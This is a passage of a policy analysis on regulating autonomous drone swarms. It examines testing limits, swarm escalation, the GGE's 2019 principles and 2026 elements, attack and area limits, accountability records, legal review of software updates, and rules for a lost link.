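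Engineers can verify some important properties of a swarm by examining a single drone. If they can prove that one drone never fires without a valid authorisation, and all the drones run the same software, the proof covers a hundred drones as well as one, because the rule applies to each drone separately and their interactions cannot break it. But a guarantee that two drones never attack the same lorry depends on how they communicate, so engineers have to examine the group. No proof about software can establish that the lorry is military. At most, it can show that the software correctly applies its own definition of a military lorry.

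Tests can reveal failures that nobody thought of, but they show how often something goes wrong only under the conditions tested. If 300 independent test missions produce no wrongful attack, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent of missions. An army that flies 1,000 missions could still make wrongful attacks on as many as ten of them. The estimate also assumes that the missions resemble the tests, and an enemy has every reason to create conditions that the testers left out.

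Physical tests with many drones are expensive, so engineers do much of the work in simulation. Kegeleirs and Birattari write that Gazebo, a widely used simulator, often struggles with more than a few dozen robots. More importantly, a simulation contains only what its makers put into it. Engineers can test the software in a second simulation that they deliberately make different from the one they used to design it. Software that works in both is more likely to work on real robots, but it may still fail.

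Kegeleirs and Birattari also criticise colleagues who assume, without verifying it, that a swarm will tolerate failures, adapt and keep working as it grows. Researchers often show only that performance is stable at a few swarm sizes, and recent findings suggest that even swarms designed to grow may have practical limits. A successful test with 20 drones is therefore weak evidence that 200 would work. Laboratory swarms are also usually dense, whereas many real missions would spread the robots thinly, which may require different software.

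Regulators already hesitate to approve civilian drone swarms because the swarms' behaviour is uncertain and it is hard to explain how they reach collective decisions. Operators usually need special permission to fly them. Military commanders face the same difficulty with much more at stake. They may know from a test report how often a swarm identified vehicles correctly on a training ground, but they have to judge for themselves whether it would do as well in a valley full of farm traffic.

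### When two swarms meet

Testing is weakest when two hostile swarms with secret software meet, an encounter Sharkey described in 2016. Two rules that make sense separately can together produce a result nobody wanted. Suppose each side programs its swarm to send two drones against every hostile drone that approaches. One side sends a scout, the other replies with two drones, the first side sends four, and by the fifth reply a side is sending 32. An engineer who tested either swarm against a few targets with fixed behaviour would not have seen this escalation.

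OFFSET came close to such an encounter. On its last two days, two teams flew their swarms over the mock town together. In the final shift, one team placed 140 physical vehicles in its launch area, and the other placed 181. But DARPA had given each team its own part of the town, and the software showed the commanders where the other team's vehicles were. One commander said they had largely ignored the other team. This is evidence that two friendly swarms can work side by side if somebody keeps them apart, but a hostile swarm would not report its position or stay in its part of the town. Adams and colleagues expected that mixing the two teams' swarms would have increased the commanders' workload.

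Hard limits still help in an encounter like this because they don't depend on the enemy's behaviour. If one side's software never sends more than six drones in response to an attack, that side will stop escalating at six. The lock that prevents unauthorised attacks also still works unless the enemy has captured or hacked the drones. Kegeleirs and Birattari warn that an attacker could infiltrate a swarm with robots that behave like members but disrupt it. In a swarm that takes votes, for example, such robots could report false sightings and draw the others away.

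An enemy can also exploit the swarm's rules without hacking it. If the swarm is set to follow every hostile drone inside the valley, a cheap decoy can lead it over a village. The operator could call the swarm back, but only after noticing the manoeuvre among everything else on the screen. Narrower limits on where the swarm may fly would keep it away from the village even if nobody noticed the decoy, but an observant enemy could work out where the swarm cannot follow.

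## What it would take to put the guiding principles into practice

To put the eleven guiding principles into practice, states would have to turn them into limits, procedures and tests that people can apply to an actual weapon. For example, a boundary that drones cannot cross may keep even an unmonitored swarm away from a village, but none of the principles requires an army to set one.

### From a principle to a requirement

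A requirement that somebody can check has to specify who must do what, at which stage, to what standard and with what proof. For the twenty drones that search a valley for military vehicles, one requirement derived from principle (c) might look like this:

- *Who and what:* The mission commander sets a boundary around the search area.
- *Stage:* The commander does so before every launch.
- *Standard:* No drone leaves the area, even if an enemy falsifies its satellite signals.
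- *Proof:* Testers fly the drones with false signals, and the army keeps position records from each mission.

Without the standard, the commander could draw the boundary around half the country. The proof is needed to show whether the drones stayed inside it, and it has to be independent of what it checks. If an enemy feeds a drone false position data, the drone will record the wrong position, so the testers need another source, such as a radar on the ground.

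Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) proposed writing requirements for human control as "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where an army will deploy it and how it will perform its tasks. The "then" part sets out how people and the machine must share control on each use. One rule might be that if drones search an inhabited area, a person must approve every target. Another might allow a ship's crew to leave missile defences switched on in the open sea, provided somebody can switch them off.

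Rules like these would give the "operational context" in principle (c) a definite consequence, which it now lacks. They are harder to apply in borderline cases. If the valley has three farms and two are abandoned, somebody has to decide whether it counts as inhabited, and that person will usually belong to the army that would benefit from the looser rule.

Many requirements also have to be in place long before a mission. SIPRI held a side event on weapons procurement at the GGE's March 2026 session. According to the event description published by UNODA, procurement is when states specify requirements for human-machine interaction and conduct legal reviews. If the contract for the drones doesn't include a lock that blocks unauthorised attacks, the commander can hardly add one just before launch.

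### The proposals of 2020 to 2022

The main proposals for putting the principles into practice share many measures. They differ mostly in how specific the measures are and whether a state may decline them.

The most detailed early proposal on procedures was the American commentary of September 2020. Besides testing, training and clear interfaces, the U.S. government recommended that developers consult legal advisers regularly, not just at the end. This is sensible because lawyers can then get a design changed before their only option is to recommend cancelling an expensive programme. The government also recommended that armies report and investigate possible violations, and that personnel not make unauthorised modifications.

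Two years later, the United States and five allies (Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom) turned much of this into a joint text. *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022) lists twelve good practices in human-machine interaction, most of them taken from earlier GGE reports. Its most interesting rule is that developers must not design autonomous functions to conduct attacks for which the human command using the weapon would not be responsible. The rule does not allow the excuse that a machine acted on its own, but it also does not specify what the command must know or be able to do.

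Other proposals concentrated on limits. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, identifies limits on the weapon, limits on its environment and human supervision as practical elements of human control. An army can limit a weapon's targets and flying time, keep civilians out of the area, or have someone watch the weapon and intervene. One of these measures can partly make up for another. For example, a drone that searches a closed stretch of sea for ten minutes needs less supervision than one that searches a town for two hours.

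In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states make such limits binding. It said they should prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It recommended that they restrict all other autonomous weapons by type of target and by duration, area and scale of use, confine them to situations without civilians, and require effective supervision and timely intervention. Under these recommendations, a swarm that attacks on its own could not operate in a valley with inhabited farms, however well it recognised tanks.

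The six states' paper covers nearly the same limits but is much less strict. To reduce the risk of unintended attacks, states "can" take measures that "control, limit, or otherwise affect" the duration, area and scale of an operation. Read literally, this includes measures that extend an operation, such as fitting the drones with bigger batteries.

There is a similar difference over proof. Brazil's roadmap of August 2020, reprinted in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a volume from a foundation linked to the Brazilian foreign ministry, proposed four "paths":

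- Governments would share their directives, rules of engagement and methods of accountability.
- A network of legal experts, with UNIDIR as its hub, would look for gaps in the law.
- Officials, companies, scientists and soldiers would meet to discuss certification and benchmarks that help engineers respect IHL.
- Contacts in foreign and science ministries would exchange doctrine and work on building confidence, including through verification measures.

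All four were meant to lead to a binding protocol. Brazil's plan had the merit of involving engineers, who know better than diplomats what a test can show. But it proposed developing standards without containing any, so it left open what a certified weapon would have to do.

The six states also called for certification procedures covering "all likely or intended use scenarios", though only "where feasible and appropriate". For a swarm, five sizes, six types of terrain, four levels of jamming and three kinds of weather already make 360 combinations to test, not counting repeat tests to check whether a result was luck. An army could reasonably conclude that full certification was not feasible, which would exempt it from the requirement. A stricter rule would let the army use the swarm only in the combinations it had tested.

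### What the 2026 elements add to principle (c)

The report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 includes a "set of elements of an instrument" in its conclusions. In March, the chair had considered attaching the elements as an annex, as the guiding principles had been in 2019, according to a United Nations transcript. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

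Presenting the adopted report a week later, In den Bosch said that the elements require control and human judgement and specify how people exercise them. According to a United Nations transcript, they also include measures on reducing risk throughout a weapon's life cycle and on responsibility and accountability. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS and the later disputes show what such measures involve. The table compares them with the 2019 principles.

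| Subject | Principles of 2019 | Draft of December 2025 | Developments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Human-machine interaction should ensure compliance | Human judgement and control; a person assesses the legal obligations | The phrase became "control and human judgement" |
| Limits on use | None | Types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | The July draft no longer restricted use to objects that are military by nature |
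| Changes during a mission | None | The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person | Turkey insisted that functions within authorised parameters remain allowed |
| Legal review | States review new weapons | States also review significant modifications | The chair adjusted the text to states' differing obligations |
| Understanding | None | Commanders and operators understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects | People "can" understand its use and effects |
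| Production and transfer | States consider the risk of proliferation | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | The chair removed the paragraph |

The most important addition is the list of limits. A commander can set these, unlike the factors in principle (c), and the December draft presents them as a way to anticipate and control a weapon's effects. The GGE had already agreed in 2023 on restricting targets, duration and area, as Digital Watch summarises. Specifying how many attacks a weapon may carry out by itself makes the old reference to "scale" more precise.

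The rule on mission parameters also goes beyond principle (c). Unlike any of the 2019 principles, it would prevent a weapon from giving itself a new type of target or a larger search area, "including through real-time machine learning".

Several provisions became weaker in 2026, and the chair removed the paragraph on production and transfer because neither "shall" nor "should" was acceptable. According to a United Nations transcript, he told delegates on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal.

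He also changed a requirement that people understand the weapon to a requirement that they can understand it, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. That is true, but an army could meet the new requirement by issuing a manual that no commander reads. It would be better to test the commanders. For example, an army could require them to predict the outcomes of 20 simulated swarm missions, including some with jamming, and to get at least 18 broadly right before they command a real mission.

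On 2 September, one delegation wanted the word "realistic" restored to the provision on simulations, as a United Nations transcript records. Mexico agreed, arguing that tests should reflect the unpredictability of actual combat, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Realism is particularly important for swarms, because a simulation in which every radio message arrives would miss most of the ways a swarm can fail.

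The July draft also required a weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in IHL, and the first three had been removed by the end, which Brazil regretted. Their removal matters because testers can measure these properties. The rule on anticipating effects may still imply some of the requirement, since a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon, but engineers would have to work out the details themselves.

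Before the final session, the ICRC asked for two additions. The first was a ban on weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC warned that such weapons would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers, and that police forces might use them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort. The second was a rule restricting attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC nonetheless considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, which suggests that it was more worried about losing the existing text than about starting from an incomplete one.

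States still disagree about what the adopted elements oblige them to do. Hours before the adoption, Turkey stated that it read the word "must" as referring only to obligations each state already had, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, the same sentence about legal reviews can describe a legal duty for some states and only good practice for others. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to review new weapons, but Turkey is not a party. The United States reviews its weapons but does not consider the article binding on all states.

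The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". States had attached the same reservation to the guiding principles in 2019.

### Limits for each drone and for the whole swarm

The valley swarm probably isn't a LAWS as long as an operator must approve each attack. But the GGE's characterisation depends on capability, so the swarm may count as one if its software has a setting for attacks without approval, even if no commander uses it. Suppose the army does use the setting and allows the six armed drones to attack any military vehicle they find in the valley within an hour.

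Under the December draft, this swarm could count as one system or six. The draft characterises a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components, which fits the whole swarm well. But each drone has its own weapon, camera and computer, so an army could argue that it is operating six armed systems. If a rule allowed one attack per system, the swarm could make either one attack or six, depending on the interpretation.

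A sensible rule would choose the level according to what each limit is for:

- *Area:* The limit has to hold for every drone. It is no use if 19 drones stay in the valley while one attacks a lorry in the next village.
- *Types of target:* This limit must also hold for every drone, since a single misclassification is enough to kill someone.
- *Duration:* The limit has to hold for the whole swarm. Otherwise the army could send fresh drones every 50 minutes and search the valley all day, although no drone ever flew for more than an hour.
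- *Number of attacks:* The limit must again hold for the whole swarm, because the commander has to judge the harm that the mission as a whole may cause.

A shared limit on attacks is hard to enforce when drones lose contact with each other. Suppose the commander allows three attacks in total, and the drones keep count by exchanging messages. If jamming splits the swarm into two groups of ten, each with three armed drones, neither group can count the other's attacks. Each group could then carry out three attacks, for a total of six.

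Engineers could prevent this by dividing the allowance before the launch. Three armed drones would each receive permission for one attack, and each of the other three could attack only if another drone transferred its unused permission. The total number of attacks could then never exceed three, even if the radio links failed, provided no drone could copy a permission. But a drone might crash with its permission unused, leaving another unable to attack a tank it had found. An army that accepted this drawback could prove that the limit held by examining the software of a single drone.

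The limit on targets involves a similar trade-off. Under the ICRC's proposal, the drones could attack a tank but not a requisitioned farm lorry carrying ammunition, which is a military target only because of its current use. The army would lose some legitimate targets, and the rule would still not protect the farmer with the army-surplus lorry. To protect the farmer, the army would have to narrow the target profile to vehicles that civilians don't own, such as tanks and missile launchers.

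### Who is accountable when drones exchange tasks

Suppose the swarm replaces a broken-down drone with one that carries a larger warhead, and the blast kills a farmer near the target. Investigators then have to establish which people made which decisions.

If the commander knew that any armed drone might carry out the attack but considered only the smallest warhead, the commander's assessment was at fault. If the developers had assured the commander, without testing it, that the software always chose a similar warhead, the developers are more at fault. If the replacement resulted from a defect that nobody could have foreseen, perhaps no individual broke the law. The state would then be responsible only if the attack itself violated international law.

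The best way to avoid this problem is to restrict the exchange of tasks in advance. The commander could set a maximum warhead size for each type of target and location, and a drone with a larger warhead could not take on the task. This rule would also make the provision on mission parameters easier to apply, because switching drones would change the mission only if the new drone's warhead exceeded the commander's maximum.

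Turkey said that this provision does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. That leaves open the difficult question of how far self-protection can go. Few people would object to a drone dodging gunfire. A drone that attacks the person firing at it may also be protecting itself, but it has added a human target to a mission against vehicles.

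Accountability also requires records, which are hard to keep in a swarm. A drone that attacks usually destroys itself and its record, and with ensemble-level control, no other drone necessarily has a complete record. The army would therefore need each drone to send others a copy of its record, including which drone attacked, why it was chosen, which software it used and when a person last gave an instruction. The drones' clocks would also need to be synchronized, or investigators might not be able to tell whether a drone struck before or after the operator cancelled the attack.

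The December draft requires internal mechanisms for investigating incidents but does not mention technical records. Without such records, an investigator would have to reconstruct the swarm's decisions from wreckage and witness accounts.

### Whether a software update needs a new legal review

Armies usually think of a legal review as part of acquiring a weapon, but the weapon's software may change every week after that. Reviewing every minor change, such as a corrected spelling mistake in a menu, would be pointless, so the proposals require a new review only for changes above some threshold, which they set differently.

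In the six states' paper, a modification to an existing weapon needs a review if it "significantly changes the use" of that weapon. In the December draft, it needs one if it has a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. These tests could lead to different decisions. Suppose an update helps the valley drones find more hidden tanks but also raises the share of civilian vehicles they mistake for military ones from 1 to 2 per cent. If 50 civilian vehicles pass through the valley during a mission, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.5 to 1. The army could argue that the drones' use has not changed, because it still uses them to search for military vehicles. Under the December wording, the update would clearly need a review.

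The U.S. government's commentary is stricter in one respect than its later joint paper. It recommends checking whether any modification to a weapon raises legal issues, and reviewing new ways of using an existing weapon if they differ significantly from those already reviewed. Expanding the swarm from 20 drones to 200 would fall under the second recommendation even if the software stayed the same, and it may change the swarm's behaviour more than most software updates do.

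During the final talks, Mexico and Belgium were concerned about limiting reviews to "substantial" modifications. The chair considered "substantially" too ambiguous and used "material" throughout his revised text instead. This probably won't help engineers much, because "material" has no clearer threshold.

A software update can change how a swarm attacks even if it leaves the targeting software alone. For example, an engineer might increase the distance drones keep from one another to prevent collisions. The wider spacing may change which drone reaches a vehicle first, and therefore which warhead hits it. A better test than checking which part of the software changed would be to run the old and new versions through the same simulated missions, with the whole swarm and with some radio links cut. If the attacks, the mistakes or the expected harm changed by more than a set amount, a lawyer would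 have to review the update before the army used it.

The army must also make sure that every drone has the approved version. If 12 drones have the update and eight do not, they may calculate their bids for a task differently and send two drones to the same target. The army also needs to check the commander's training, since a commander who learned to predict the old version may misjudge the new one.

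Software that keeps learning during a mission creates a harder problem, because the version that attacks is no longer the one that lawyers reviewed. The simplest solution is to let the drones collect data in flight but prevent them from changing their targeting rules until testers have examined the new rules. This would lose some of the benefit of learning, particularly against an enemy that changes its camouflage every day.

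### What must happen when the link fails

The December draft has no separate rule for a lost link. It accepts a timer in place of a person who can intervene, so an army could just set the mission to end after an hour. If the link failed after five minutes, the drones could keep attacking for another 55 minutes with no one able to stop them.

A stricter requirement would make permission to attack expire unless someone renewed it. The operator's station could send a signal every 30 seconds, each valid for one minute. A drone without a valid signal could continue searching but not start an attack. Drones could relay the signal to others behind a ridge, as long as the minute was counted from when the station sent it. Otherwise, they might extend an old permission by relaying it among themselves after the link to the station had failed.

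A person must also renew the signal, because automatic renewal by a computer would show only that the radio works. The system could require the operator to confirm every few minutes that nothing has changed in the valley, though a busy operator might soon confirm without looking.

This arrangement applies to each drone separately. If eight of the twenty lose contact, those eight stop attacking and the others continue. An enemy can stop the attacks by jamming the link, as with any authorisation that expires, so states would disagree about how long a permission should last. Norway's position suggests a short period near farms, while Israel would be more likely to accept limits the commander set before launch.

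The drones also need instructions for what to do next. In an inhabited valley, they should normally disarm their warheads and fly home, because blowing themselves up over a farm would be dangerous and landing with a live warhead would leave behind something like an unexploded bomb. If the enemy is also interfering with their navigation, they may not find their way back, so testers have to try both failures at once.

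### National practice, binding rules and verification

The main advantage of national implementation is that an army could adopt almost all of these requirements immediately by issuing its own directive. A country can also adapt the rules to its own weapons and change them when a test goes badly, without waiting for 128 parties to agree. Governments can still develop a common understanding without a treaty. For instance, UNIDIR held four workshops during the final GGE session at which delegates applied IHL to realistic scenarios.

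The disadvantage is that each government sets its own standard and judges whether it has met it. The six states said they intended to implement their good practices "as appropriate" and share their experience voluntarily. A government under pressure can relax such rules without telling anyone. It would be most tempted to do so in a war against an enemy with good jammers, when the rule on expiring permissions would hinder its army most. Austria warned in September 2026 that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the application of international law.

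In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE, Stop Killer Robots asked states to make the requirements for reviews, testing and training legally binding by deleting the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the section that sets them out. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements.

A binding rule is harder to abandon in an emergency and gives military lawyers a firmer basis for objecting, but it can still be vague. A treaty requiring that commanders "adequately" anticipate a swarm's effects could leave them as much freedom as principle (c), while a national directive with a one-minute limit on permissions would leave them very little. Supporters of a treaty therefore need it to be both binding and detailed, and the negotiations of 2026 suggest that states give up detail to reach consensus.

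A common objection to binding rules is that nobody can verify software. Two drones may look identical even if only one requires a person's approval before it attacks. An army could install a different version of the software hours after an inspection. States are also unlikely to show each other their code. Turkey stated before the adoption that nothing in the elements should require sharing source code or training data. Even an inspector with the full code would struggle to prove how a large swarm behaves.

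Supporters of a treaty can reply that the law of war has never depended on inspections of this kind. No inspector can know what a commander intends before an attack, yet states agree that deliberately attacking civilians is illegal. The CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system either. Such rules work mainly through training, military discipline, investigations and the political consequences of being caught.

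An army could also allow a partial check by depositing a digital fingerprint of its approved software with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and it doesn't reveal the software. After a suspicious attack, investigators could compare it with the software in a recovered drone. A match would show that the drone ran the approved version, but not that this version was adequate. Investigators would also need to find a drone whose memory survived or rely on the army to hand one over, and a dishonest army could hand over one that wasn't used in the attack.

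The reply is convincing for a state's own forces. A government that wants its commanders to obey a rule can inspect its own software, and a court can demand the records. The reply is much less reassuring to a government that fears an enemy will secretly remove the need for human approval and gain a few seconds in every engagement. No available check would reliably detect that before a war. Such a government may still accept limits that barely weaken its forces, such as a fixed search area, but it will be reluctant to accept one that lets an enemy stop its attacks by jamming.

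Brazil argued in 2020 that states should not wait for the technology to mature before starting negotiations. Treaties regulated nuclear, chemical and biological weapons only after they were in service, but autonomous weapons were still being developed. States would still find it easier to agree on records and expiring permissions for swarms now than after several armies have bought thousands of drones without them. However, negotiators who start early may write rules for designs that engineers soon abandon. A limit on the number of attacks or the age of a permission is less likely to become obsolete than a rule about a particular control architecture, because it applies however the drones coordinate.
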